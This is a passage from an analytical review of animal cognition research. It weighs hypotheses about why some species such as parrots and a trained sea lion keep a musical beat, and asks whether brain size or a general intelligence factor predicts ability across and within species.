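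Ronan, a sea lion, can keep a beat, which counts against the vocal learning hypothesis because sea lions are not known to learn complex sounds. Songbirds also pose a problem for the hypothesis, because they are excellent vocal learners and people often keep them in homes with music, yet nobody has reported a pet songbird dancing to it.

Patel (2021), in *Vocal learning as a preadaptation for the evolution of human beat perception*, responded by treating vocal learning as a matter of degree. Parrots and humans are "high vocal learners", ranking above songbirds because they can imitate a wider range of sounds. Patel argues that these animals get an internal reward for predicting the timing of complex sounds, because this helps them learn the sounds. Since motor planning areas make these predictions, the animals also tend to move. The revised hypothesis predicts that only high vocal learners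 will keep a beat spontaneously, and then only in short bouts unless evolution has refined the ability further. This is easier to defend because a sea lion trained to keep a beat no longer refutes the hypothesis, but it leaves open which animals could learn to do so.

The anatomy of bird brains gives the revision some independent support. Songbirds and parrots both have a "core" song system of connected motor, basal ganglia and thalamic regions that controls the syrinx, the bird's voice organ. Parrots also have a "shell" system around the core, which songbirds lack. Parrots shape sounds by moving their muscular tongues up, down, forwards and backwards, and Patel suggests that the shell helps them control the tongue separately from the syrinx. The parrot's core system connects to the brainstem cells that control the tongue, while the corresponding region in songbirds connects only to the cells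 for the syrinx.

To explain why better vocal ability might lead a bird to bob its head to a beat, the neuroscientists Mukta Chakraborty and Erich Jarvis proposed that the genetic changes behind the shell also gave neighbouring motor areas, which control the rest of the body, better access to sound. Nobody has yet shown that the shell plays any part in dancing.

Patel's 2024 paper proposes a parallel in humans. People have a brain pathway that controls vocal pitch and links auditory cortex to an upper part of the premotor cortex. Patel suggests that the genetic changes behind this pathway's evolution also happened to strengthen a nearby route, which runs from auditory cortex through the angular gyrus to premotor areas for the hands, arms and feet. If so, people with stronger connections along this route should be better at keeping a beat, and the route should be stronger in humans than in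 other primates.

Penhune (2024), in *How different are the differences?*, cites studies that fit the first prediction. Some link tapping ability to the structure of the arcuate fasciculus, a fibre bundle that lies partly on the proposed route. But practice could strengthen the fibres, so these correlations don't show whether the structure or the ability came first.

### Gradual change in primates

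In *Are non-human primates capable of rhythmic entrainment?*, Hugo Merchant and Henkjan Honing start from the similarities between primates. Their gradual audiomotor evolution hypothesis proposes that all primates can time a single interval, while the ability to time a series of beats developed gradually and is greatest in humans. Macaques should therefore rival people at reproducing one interval but do much worse at synchronising with a series of beats, which is what experiments have found. The hypothesis also predicts that species more closely related to humans will tend to have more of the components of beat keeping.

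The 2026 version by Háden and Honing adds a role for reward. In this account, as the connections between hearing and movement grew stronger, they also became more closely tied to the brain's reward system, which made moving in time satisfying in itself. Other primates should be able to detect regular sounds and match a tempo, but they should depend on training and treats, time their movements less consistently and generalise less well. Much of this describes existing macaque results, so the harder test will be in apes, for which data are scarce.

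Merchant now disagrees with Honing about what macaques can do. The continuum Merchant proposed with Rajendran and colleagues depends on four components, which Háden and Honing list as detecting patterns in sound, predicting them, feedback between hearing and movement, and learning through reward. This account predicts that some animals that don't learn sounds can keep a beat if someone finds the right reward. In *When reward is right, macaques can have rhythm*, Merchant, Castillo-Almazán and colleagues call reward fundamental to getting monkeys to use their predictive abilities.

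Háden and Honing object that the four-components account lists functions without explaining how they evolved or what brain mechanisms produce them. This seems right, and the omission makes the account hard to refute. If an animal fails to keep a beat, a weak component or the wrong reward can always be blamed. The account would become testable if researchers measured each component separately and used the results to predict which new species will succeed.

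### Oscillators that lock on to sound

The fourth account treats beat keeping as much less special. Groups of neurons fire in rhythm throughout the brain, and a rhythmic system can synchronise with a regular outside signal, as a firefly synchronises its flashing with its neighbours'. In neural resonance theory, auditory rhythms synchronise with regular sound, and motor rhythms then synchronise with the auditory ones. The only special requirement is a link between the auditory and motor systems. Charles Darwin had a similar intuition in 1871, when he wrote that the perception of rhythm "is probably common to all animals".

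On this coupled-oscillator account, many species should be able to keep a beat, and those that don't must lack motivation, practice, a suitable movement or strong enough coupling. In *A widespread animal communication tempo may resonate with the receiver's brain*, Amichay, Balasubramanian and Abrams (2026) surveyed published data and found many distantly related species signalling at about 0.5–4 pulses per second, or 30–240 bpm. In their models, small circuits of typical neurons responded most strongly in that range, which hints at a mechanism shared across species. This might help explain why animals notice such signals, but it doesn't show that they can move in time with them.

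The evidence from human brain recordings is weaker than it once looked. Researchers reported that listeners' brain waves contain extra activity at the frequencies of the perceived metre, even where the sound itself has little energy. According to Háden and Honing, an attempt by several laboratories to reproduce this key result failed. Computer models also show that ordinary responses to each successive sound can produce similar peaks at these frequencies without any internal oscillator.

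### Phase correction and period correction

Oscillator models are still useful because they describe exactly how an animal recovers from an error. Rouse, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Beat Keeping in a Sea Lion As Coupled Oscillation*, used one to analyse Ronan's timing. With the phase angle in degrees and late movements counted as positive, their first equation becomes:

next phase = phase + 360° × (1 − time between beats / animal's own period) − α × 57.3° × sin(phase)

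The animal's own period is the time between its movements if it makes no corrections. The middle term is the new error that builds up on each beat because this period doesn't match the music. The last term is *phase correction*, which shifts the next movement towards the beat but leaves the animal's underlying rate alone. Its strength is α. For small errors, an α of 0.5 removes about half the error on each beat, and an α of 1 removes nearly all of it. (The 57.3° converts from radians, the unit in which researchers report α.)

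*Period correction* changes the underlying rate itself, so an animal that is late speeds up and stays faster. Its strength is β:

next rate = current rate + β × 57.3° × sin(phase)

Here the rate is how many degrees of its own cycle the animal completes between one beat and the next. An animal with the right rate completes 360°.

If an animal naturally bobs at 108 bpm and the metronome plays at 120, then without any correction it falls 36° further behind on every beat. With phase correction alone, at α = 0.9, it settles where each correction cancels the new 36°, which requires sin(phase) = 36 / (0.9 × 57.3), or about 0.70. The animal ends up 44° late, or 62 milliseconds. It can't stay closer than this, because if it reached the beat, the correction would drop to zero and it would fall behind again. At 96 bpm, by the same calculation, it ends up 61° early, and it is exactly on the beat only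 at 108.

Period correction eventually removes this offset, but if it is weak this takes a long time. For the same animal starting on the beat at 120 bpm, with α = 0.9 throughout, the equations give:

| Period correction | After 3 beats | After 10 beats | After 20 beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 43° late | 44° late | 44° late |
| Weak (β = 0.05) | 42° late | 26° late | 14° late |
| Strong (β = 0.45) | 28° late | 3° late | less than 1° off |

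In a short trial, an animal with weak period correction will on average lag behind fast music and run ahead of slow music, as Ronan did in 2013.

### Does Ronan use the same mechanism as people?

Rouse and colleagues measured Ronan's corrections by disturbing the metronome. She bobbed to a new tempo, 85 bpm, until the clicks abruptly changed tempo or shifted in phase by 3, 8, 15 or 25%. She completed 160 of these trials and 80 undisturbed ones, and typically recovered from a disturbance within a few beats. The researchers then found the values of α and β that best matched her average response in each condition. The fit was close, with a typical error of about 3°.

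Ronan's average α was 0.894, almost the same as the 0.875 an earlier study found in people playing a keyboard with a metronome. Her average β was only 0.047, compared with 0.450 for the keyboard players. Rouse and colleagues conclude from the similarities that sea lions and humans probably share old, widespread mechanisms. Patel thinks Ronan may use a different mechanism because her β was so much lower, perhaps one that relies more on structures below the cortex.

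The match in α means less than it appears to, because Ronan's average depends on which disturbances the experimenters chose. Her α was 0.4 when nothing changed and rose as high as 1.8 after the largest tempo changes, whereas most human studies treat α as roughly constant. Rouse and colleagues suggest that she made little effort on easy trials and became more attentive after a big disruption. The comparison of β also has problems, because the keyboard players performed a melody while the tempo changed continuously, whereas Ronan repeated a single movement and faced sudden changes.

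A good fit also doesn't show that an oscillator is responsible. Any system that gradually corrects its timing errors will produce a similar recovery curve, whether it consists of coupled neural rhythms or a specialised prediction circuit. Rouse and colleagues say their results don't settle which mechanism is involved.

In 2025, Cook and colleagues responded to Patel's inference by citing their new tests, in which Ronan's tendency to lag at fast tempos and lead at slow ones had largely disappeared. They also note that this tendency is stronger in young children than in adults. If practice removes it in both species, the tendency is poor evidence that their mechanisms differ. This substantially weakens Patel's case, but the 2025 tests used steady metronomes and so did not measure β again. Ronan may have developed stronger period correction, or she may have learned to start at the right rate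 for tempos close to those she had practised for years. Repeating the 2016 experiment would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### How the four accounts fare

The table takes the critics' reading of the macaque data.

| Account | Parrots dance without training | Pet songbirds apparently don't | A sea lion learned to keep a beat | Trained macaques match only the tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
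| Vocal learning, 2006 | Predicted | Allowed | Contradicts it, unless sea lions turn out to be vocal learners | Predicted |
| Vocal learning, 2021 and 2024 | Fits, by design | Fits, by design | Outside its main claim | Outside its main claim |
| Gradual audiomotor evolution | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Predicted |
| Four components | Allowed | Allowed | Fits | Allowed |
| Coupled oscillators | Fits | Needs another explanation | Predicted | Needs another explanation |

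The original vocal learning hypothesis made the clearest predictions, and Ronan is a serious problem for it. Patel argues that nobody has tested sea lions' vocal learning with modern methods and that some of their seal relatives are good at it. That is a fair reason to test sea lions, but until someone finds the ability in them, the evidence is against the hypothesis. Macaques are a second counterexample if Rajendran and colleagues are right about them.

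By contrast, the coupled-oscillator account explains Ronan easily but has trouble with macaques, which had a reward, a suitable movement and long training. Its defenders can say that the coupling between hearing and movement is weak in macaques, but then the explanation depends mostly on the strength of that coupling, which brings the account close to its rivals. *From beat to syntax* (2026) notes that the gradual audiomotor evolution hypothesis and Patel's work agree that humans have a strengthened route between auditory and motor areas, though they disagree about why it evolved.

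Most plausibly, timing machinery is widespread, the connection from hearing to movement varies between species, and motivation determines which animals use it unprompted. Schmidt and Kaplan suggest that training with rewards might create or unmask connections that an animal doesn't normally use. That would make Ronan consistent with this explanation.

### Dedicated circuit or specific connection

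Beat keeping could depend on a dedicated circuit that evolved for the beat and does little else, or on a specific connection between parts of the brain that all have other functions. Evidence that beat keeping needs particular wiring doesn't show that the wiring evolved for keeping a beat.

Parrots are strong evidence that keeping a beat doesn't require a dedicated circuit. As far as anyone knows, wild parrots don't move to a beat, so natural selection would not have favoured a circuit for it. Their ability is probably a by-product of circuits that serve another function.

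Patel thinks the human ability to keep a beat also began as a by-product, but that natural selection later strengthened it because moving together had social benefits. That would explain why people can stay on the beat for much longer than Snowball the cockatoo. Háden and Honing go further and argue that beat processing is domain-specific, citing newborns' responses and people's greater skill with heard rhythms than with seen ones. But a strong connection between auditory and motor areas would also explain both findings. The regions involved have many other uses. The putamen and premotor cortex help control voluntary movement in general, and the angular gyrus receives visual and touch signals as well as sound. The evidence for this connection is therefore better than the evidence for a circuit dedicated to beat keeping.

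A songbird's brain can link hearing to movement and anticipate what comes next, but perhaps only for the one song it has learned. Schmidt and Kaplan describe experiments in which researchers repeatedly played a songbird its own song. Neurons in its motor areas began to respond, and eventually became active just before key transitions, as if the bird were predicting them. Other sounds did not have this effect.

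If beat keeping depends on a dedicated circuit or a specific connection, it can vary independently of overall brain size, because the total number of neurons doesn't determine how well two particular regions communicate. If bigger brains tend to have stronger connections of every kind, scale could explain why humans keep a beat better than macaques, but not why parrots, whose brains are smaller than macaques', also do.

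Patel has proposed scanning Ronan's brain and comparing its auditory–motor connections with those of sea lions that never had rhythm training. Unusually strong connections in Ronan would suggest that learning to keep a beat had changed them, or that she was exceptional to begin with. If hers look ordinary, many other sea lions may already have the connections they need to keep a beat.

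## Comparisons across species of brain size and ability

The single-axis view could still be right about most other abilities, even if beat keeping depends on particular brain connections. Biologists have tested this view by checking whether species that do well on one task also do well on others, and whether the successful species have bigger brains.

### Primates that do well at most things

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, pooled decades of laboratory experiments on non-human primates. The experiments covered 24 genera (groups of closely related species) and used 30 test procedures for nine kinds of problem. In one kind, an animal faced several strings, often crossing, and could pull only one to get the food tied to it. The researchers ranked the genera on each procedure, then fitted a statistical model in which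 a genus could be good overall, good at one kind of problem, or both. The genera differed in overall performance, with great apes doing best, and none stood out on a particular kind of problem.

This is close to what the single-axis view predicts, although Deaner and colleagues call a one-dimensional ranking of animals flawed. They claim only that some primates are better at something useful in many situations. The evidence is also limited. Eight of the 24 genera appear in only one procedure, all the problems were non-social, and the researchers left out studies that found no meaningful difference between genera.

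In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used reports of natural behaviour instead. They searched more than 4,000 articles for examples of innovation, social learning, tool use and extracting hidden food, and took figures for tactical deception from an earlier survey. This gave them five measures for 62 primate species, corrected for the amount of research on each species. All ten correlations between the measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74, and the first principal component explained 65% of the variance. The published correlations give an effective dimensionality of about 2.0, out of a possible 5.

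Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so 62 species are not 62 independent pieces of evidence. If one ancestor was good at both using tools and learning from others, all its descendants might be too. Reader and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with *independent contrasts*, which compare the changes along neighbouring branches of the family tree. This tests whether a lineage that gained more tool use than its sister lineage also gained more social learning. The first component's share fell to 53%, but all five measures still contributed to it, so shared ancestry alone doesn't explain the general pattern in primates.

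Observers may also be more inclined to describe an ape's behaviour as clever, but removing the great apes made little difference. The general score also predicted the laboratory rankings of Deaner and colleagues reasonably well (r² = 0.36, or 36% of the variance), even though the two methods are very different.

Primates' scores on this axis do not rise steadily with how closely they are related to humans. Apes had the highest average score, but Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) did not differ significantly from one another. Reader and colleagues infer that high scores evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

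### Which measure of the brain

The scale claim is also true only if these scores rise with brain size. *Bigger is smarter* (2007) reports a follow-up study by Deaner and others, in which overall brain size predicted primates' cognitive performance well. The size of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, predicted it no better, and measures that corrected for body size predicted it poorly.

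Reader and colleagues compared their general score with four measures based on parts of the brain:

| Brain measure | r² across species | r² allowing for ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex volume (logarithm) | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Neocortex and striatum, relative to brainstem | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Neocortex, relative to rest of brain | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Neocortex beyond what the rest of the brain predicts | 0.01 | 0.03 |

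The figure for neocortex volume falls from 55% to 19% after allowing for ancestry, so much of the apparent link comes from differences between a few large branches of the primate tree. The last measure shows no link, but Reader and colleagues consider it unsatisfactory because other parts of the brain may have evolved together with the neocortex, which would hide a real relationship.

Body size makes these comparisons harder to interpret. *Whatever you want*, a 2019 study of primate brain evolution, notes that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primates. It is therefore hard to tell whether ability goes with brain size or with body size. But removing the effect of body size completely leaves very little variation in brain size to study.

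Researchers usually compromise by dividing brain size by body mass raised to some power, and the choice of power can reverse a ranking. A capuchin has a brain of about 67 cm³ and weighs roughly 3 kg, while a gorilla has a brain of about 490 cm³ and weighs roughly 120 kg. With a power of 2/3, as in the classic encephalisation quotient (EQ), the capuchin's relative brain size is about 1.6 times the gorilla's. *A farewell to EQ*, a 2021 preprint, estimates the power at 0.27 by comparing males and females in primate species where the sexes differ greatly in size. With that power, the gorilla's relative brain size is about 2.7 times the capuchin's.

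Using absolute brain size avoids this choice, but elephants and whales have larger brains than people. Deaner acknowledged this in a statement from Grand Valley State University and concluded that some correction for body size is probably needed. This weakens the scale claim, which was supposed to rank species before anyone tested them. Researchers have several defensible ways to measure scale, and they are choosing between them partly by how well each fits the test results. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000) had already warned in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition* that different ways of scaling the brain produce different results.

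### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published the largest experiment on the scale claim, in which they gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, watches the experimenter move it to another, and has to search in the new place. Absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other measure the team tried, including brain volume relative to body size.

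Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none of those were crows or ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave these birds the cylinder task in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. Their five ravens succeeded on every trial, as the chimpanzees had in the earlier study, with brains about one twenty-fifth the size. Jackdaws, whose brains are about 5 cm³, scored 97%, compared with 95% for bonobos and 94% for gorillas. Rhesus macaques, whose brains are about 17 times larger than a jackdaw's, had scored only 80%.

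Ravens and chimpanzees both got full marks, so the task can't show that they are equally good at restraining themselves, and a harder version might separate them. But the macaques scored well below full marks, so their comparison with the jackdaws does count against the scale claim. One possible explanation is experience with transparent surfaces, which the crows, ravens and jackdaws had all encountered before. Four of the original seven bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about the tube. If so, the original experiment underestimated some birds and made the link with brain size look stronger than it was.

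Kabadayi and colleagues found that larger-brained species performed better among the ten bird species with data. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis of MacLean's data, reports a similar link in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but no significant link in other mammals (p = 0.71). The non-significant result is weak evidence, because MacLean's team tested few other mammals. *Motor self-regulation in goats (Capra aegagrus hircus) in a detour-reaching task* points out that almost all the mammals given the cylinder task are primates or members of the dog family. Goats performed only slightly worse than their brain size predicts. These results suggest that brain size is useful for comparing animals with similar kinds of brains but unreliable for comparing distant relatives.

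It is also debatable whether the two tasks measure self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that they don't, and Kabadayi and colleagues agree, since the animal never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. When researchers do offer that choice, size predicts performance poorly even among parrots. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots outperformed three species of macaw, two of them larger than the greys.

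### Apes, young children and ravens

Most of these studies leave out humans and social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) included both in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks, lasting three to five hours in total, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and understanding causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

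On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of trials, and orangutans on about 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded on about 74% and the apes on only 33–36%. Species accounted for 14% of the variation in physical scores and 72% of the variation in social scores. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both sets of tasks. The children and chimpanzees also had different strengths within the physical tasks, despite their similar overall scores. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using a stick as a tool, for instance, while the children were better at following hidden objects and judging causes before acting.

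There are two serious objections. The first is that the match on physical tasks depends on the age of the children tested. They were two and a half, while the chimpanzees were ten on average, and human adults would do far better. Herrmann and colleagues chose that age to test children before schooling, and argue that early social skills allow people to learn the others. The second objection is that the partner in every social task was a human, which could have favoured the children, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people.

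A later reanalysis of the scores of individual chimpanzees and children found a spatial factor, but no separate physical and social factors. This counts against the idea that physical and social abilities are separate faculties. It doesn't remove the difference between the species' profiles, because patterns among individuals can differ from patterns among species.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) adapted a battery of cognitive tests used with apes for eight hand-raised ravens. The ravens did about as well as the apes on most of the tests, but worse on spatial tasks. In an earlier study, macaques and baboons had also performed much like apes. If chimpanzees, baboons and ravens all get similar scores, brain size is a poor predictor of those scores.

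Pika and colleagues describe an experiment in which four parrot species, including African greys, performed at chance on all six scales of the battery. They doubt that this reflects the parrots' real abilities, partly because it contradicts other research and partly because their testers had not raised them. That is plausible, but the same caution should apply to good results. The two people who tested the ravens had hand-raised them, and the eight birds came from only four families.

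### Exceptional memories

Birds that store food provide a more direct example of a specialised ability. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. In laboratory tests by Olson and colleagues in 1995, nutcrackers remembered locations better than related birds that rely less on stored food. They did not remember colours better, so a general difference in memory would not explain the results.

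Food-storing species also tend to have a larger hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, relative to the rest of the forebrain. However, in 2003 Anders Brodin and Ken Lundborg combined the available data on crows and tits and found no significant relationship between hippocampus size and reliance on storing food. A year later Jeffrey Lucas and others, including Brodin, found that European species had larger hippocampi than North American ones, for unknown reasons. When they accounted for this difference, they did find a relationship. The behavioural evidence for a specialised spatial memory is therefore stronger than the evidence that hippocampus size explains it.

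Ravens store food too, but they scored lowest on the battery's spatial tasks. Tracking food under moving cups may have little to do with remembering where they hid it. Pika and colleagues also suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. Either way, a low "space" score on a battery designed for apes is weak evidence about whether a bird can find its food in the wild.

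The best-known case in apes is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto. In an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for as little as 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and participants had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. At the shortest exposure, Ayumu was right on about 80% of trials and university students on about 40%, so chimpanzees seemed to be better than humans at this task.

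But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. His results therefore show that a chimpanzee, with little more than a quarter of a human's brain volume, can match trained people at a demanding memory task, not that chimpanzees have better memories than people. That is still surprising if brain size determines performance. Other chimpanzees in the experiment did worse, so Ayumu's success may partly reflect unusual individual ability.

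### Beat keeping against brain size

Brain size can be misleading because neurons are more densely packed in some brains than in others. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in 28 species of bird by turning brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei. They found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Many of these neurons are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals.

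The table lists these counts, and similar ones for mammals, alongside what experiments have shown about beat keeping. Brain sizes are approximate, and the chimpanzee's neuron count is an estimate.

| Animal | Beat keeping | Brain (g) | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | 1,350 | 16 billion |
| California sea lion | Yes, in one trained animal | 300–400 | Unknown |
| Sulphur-crested cockatoo | Yes, without formal training | 10 | 1.1 billion |
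| Budgerigar | Yes, with a flashing metronome, after training | 1.5 | 0.15 billion |
| Chimpanzee | Not shown | 370 | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | Disputed; only tempo matching, on the critics' reading | 90 | 1.7 billion |
| Dog | Not shown, but apparently never trained | 90 | 0.4–0.6 billion |
| Rat | Not shown with music | 2 | 0.03 billion |
| Raven | Apparently untested | 14 | 1.2 billion |

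Leaving out the raven, there are four beat keepers and four other species, which makes 16 pairs. The beat keeper has the larger brain in eight pairs and the smaller brain in seven. In the remaining pair, the sea lion and chimpanzee, the sizes are too close to rank. Brain size therefore predicts beat keeping about as well as chance. Neuron counts do slightly better, with the beat keeper ahead in seven of the 12 pairs that have figures. But a chimpanzee has about six times as many of these neurons as a cockatoo, so the scale claim fails for that pair on both measures.

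Reader and colleagues predicted that primates with high general scores would perform strongly on "all aspects of cognition". Chimpanzees and macaques both belong to high-scoring groups, but neither has clearly shown that it can keep a beat. Keeping a beat requires an animal to find a pattern and predict what comes next. That would normally count as cognition if the task were visual, which is a reason not to treat beat keeping as only a motor skill.

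Beat keeping may be related to intelligence. Parrots have many forebrain neurons for their size, and the 2017 study *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* groups them with great apes and corvids (the crow family) as the animals that will wait longest for a better reward. Their dancing could therefore be a sign of high general ability, but evidence from parrots alone can't distinguish this from a separate ability to keep a beat.

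Chimpanzees are a useful comparison because they also do well on general tasks. Schachner and colleagues found spontaneous synchrony in parrots including Alex, an African grey, yet African greys scored at chance on the battery that chimpanzees handled well. This apparent double dissociation deserves little weight while the parrots' scores on that battery are in such doubt.

Corvids would provide a better comparison. A raven is close to a cockatoo in both brain size and number of forebrain neurons, and it does well on general tasks. If ravens couldn't learn to keep a beat, neither brain size nor neuron number would probably explain the difference. Corvids may differ from parrots in this ability, since they are songbirds and pet songbirds apparently don't dance. But few people keep ravens at home with music playing, and no one seems to have published an experiment on training a corvid to follow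 a beat.

The species that failed to synchronise in the table might succeed in better tests. In *An ecological approach to measuring synchronization abilities across the animal kingdom*, Henry, Cook and colleagues (2021) argue that experimenters often choose tempos that suit humans instead of the species they are testing. The bonobo that drummed in time with a person did so at 252–288 beats per minute, while popular songs average about 120. Henry and colleagues expect the list of species that can synchronise to grow.

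The comparison rests on very few independent data points. Cockatoos and budgerigars are both parrots and may have inherited their ability from a common ancestor, so the four beat keepers represent only three lineages, and the evidence for one of those comes from a single sea lion. Among the other four species, only macaques have had long training aimed at following a beat. With so few cases, a moderate link between brain size and beat keeping could easily go unnoticed. The cockatoo shows that a large brain isn't necessary, but the claim that a large brain isn't sufficient depends mainly on chimpanzees and macaques.

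## Test batteries given to many individuals of one species

Spearman first found a general factor in differences among individual people. Comparing species reveals little about differences of this kind. To look for a general factor within an animal species, researchers give many of its members the same battery of tasks and check whether those that do well on one task also do well on the others.

### Mice and other animals

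In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks: fearing a signal, avoiding a place, finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart and navigating in water. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later paper from the same group, explains that the tasks made different demands on the senses and movement, and that the researchers chose a genetically varied strain to get large individual differences. All the correlations between tasks were positive, and a single factor explained 38% of the variance.

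The 38% is less than it sounds. If it is the share of variance explained by a first principal component, the average correlation between tasks can't have been more than about 0.23. Random scores for 56 mice on five unrelated tasks would give a first component that explains a little under 30% of the variance.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes a follow-up study that tested whether the successful mice were just calmer or fitter. Researchers took 21 other measurements from 43 mice, including swimming speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Activity, physical condition and fear did not explain the general factor. It did correlate with a tendency to explore, but mice given anti-anxiety drugs explored more and learned no better. In other experiments, the general factor predicted how well mice reasoned, for example when they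 had to work out the meaning of a new item by ruling out familiar ones.

Most of the animal batteries in the table come from a review by Burkart and colleagues. The honeybee figures come from *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed another team's experiments. The studies used different statistical methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

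| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (Matzel, 2003) | 56 | 5 | 38% |
| Mice (Locurto, 2003) | 60 | 6, plus activity and stress measures | 19% |
| Rhesus macaques (1997) | 30 | 6 | 48% |
| New Zealand robins (2015) | 16 | 6 | 34% |
| Border collies (2016) | 68 | 6 | 17% |
| Honeybees (2024) | 29 and 21 | 3 | 47% and 52% |

Some of the high figures are weak evidence. The macaques ranged from young adults to animals over 29 years old, and their general scores fell with age, so ageing may account for part of the 48%. Random scores for 16 robins on six unrelated tasks would give a first component that explains roughly a third of the variance, about what the robins showed. All six tasks did contribute to the component in the same direction, which is better evidence because it would happen by chance only about once in 32 times.

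The honeybee study can't test whether one factor is enough, because it used only three tasks and a single-factor model can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly. In the smaller sample, the factor's loading on simple associative learning was 0.997, so the "general" factor was nearly identical to performance on that one task.

Studies of wild animals have found weaker evidence of a general factor. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, no two tasks correlated significantly and the first component captured 20.4% of the variance. The study counted a general factor as present if every task contributed positively to it and it explained more than 30% of the variance. That threshold is poor because with three tasks the first component always captures at least 33%, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

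### The average correlation

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided this problem by analysing the correlations themselves. The average of 555 correlations from animal studies was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. They regard this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite a reanalysis of an extended version of these data, in which a general factor explained 30% of the variance. They take this as support for a "Law of General Intelligence", the psychologist Christopher Chabris's proposal that cognitive abilities correlate positively in any species with a structured nervous system.

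These two conclusions are much closer than they appear. If every pair of six tasks correlates at 0.185, the first component explains 32% of the variance, but the effective dimensionality is still 5.1 out of 6. Scores on one task account for only about 3% of the variance in scores on another (0.185²), so a real positive manifold can be almost useless for predicting how a particular animal will do on a particular task.

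Unreliable tests could be making relationships look weaker than they are. The correlation researchers observe is roughly the true one multiplied by √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2), where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that isn't measurement error. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, which tested up to 187 pheasants, shows signs of this. Even similar tasks were weakly correlated, and only three of six correlations were statistically significant.

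### The argument over apes

In *Are there geniuses among the apes?*, Herrmann and Call (2012) analysed two sets of scores. One came from 23 apes of four species on eight non-social tasks, and the other from the 106 chimpanzees that Herrmann's team had compared with children. Some apes did well on many tasks, and one female was exceptional, but Herrmann and Call found no general factor, only clusters of related abilities, such as inference and learning.

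Chance alone would produce a few all-round clever apes even without a general factor. If chimpanzees had five independent abilities, about three in every 106 would be above average on all five.

In *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, Hopkins and colleagues (2014) tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks, most of them from the same battery, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found a general factor and estimated that genetic differences accounted for 53% of the variation in it. The results were stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

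Part of the disagreement is about method. Researchers often *rotate* components, which means redividing the same variance so that each component depends on only a few tests. This spreads whatever all the tests share over several components. When Hopkins and colleagues rotated theirs, the general factor seemed to disappear. Burkart and colleagues recommend leaving components unrotated, but every table of scores has an unrotated first component, so finding one is not evidence of a general factor. The case for a general factor depends on whether that component is larger than chance would produce and whether all the tests contribute to it. Hopkins and colleagues' factor passed a test against chance, but a later analysis put the tasks' loadings on it between 0.05 and 0.61, so at least one task contributed almost nothing.

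The failure to find a general factor in the other 106 chimpanzees is not strong evidence against one either. *The Structure of Individual Differences*, the 2010 analysis of their scores, also found no single general factor in the two-year-old children. Researchers routinely find one in older people, so the battery may be bad at detecting it. Burkart and colleagues note that scores on some of its tasks hardly varied.

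The best way to deal with noisy tests is to repeat them. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave 48 apes of four species six tasks in ten sessions over a year and a half. The apes' scores depended mostly on stable differences between individuals rather than on passing circumstances or the group they lived in. Using extra data from the same apes, the researchers found substantial positive correlations among the non-social tasks. The social tasks did not correlate with the non-social tasks or with one another.

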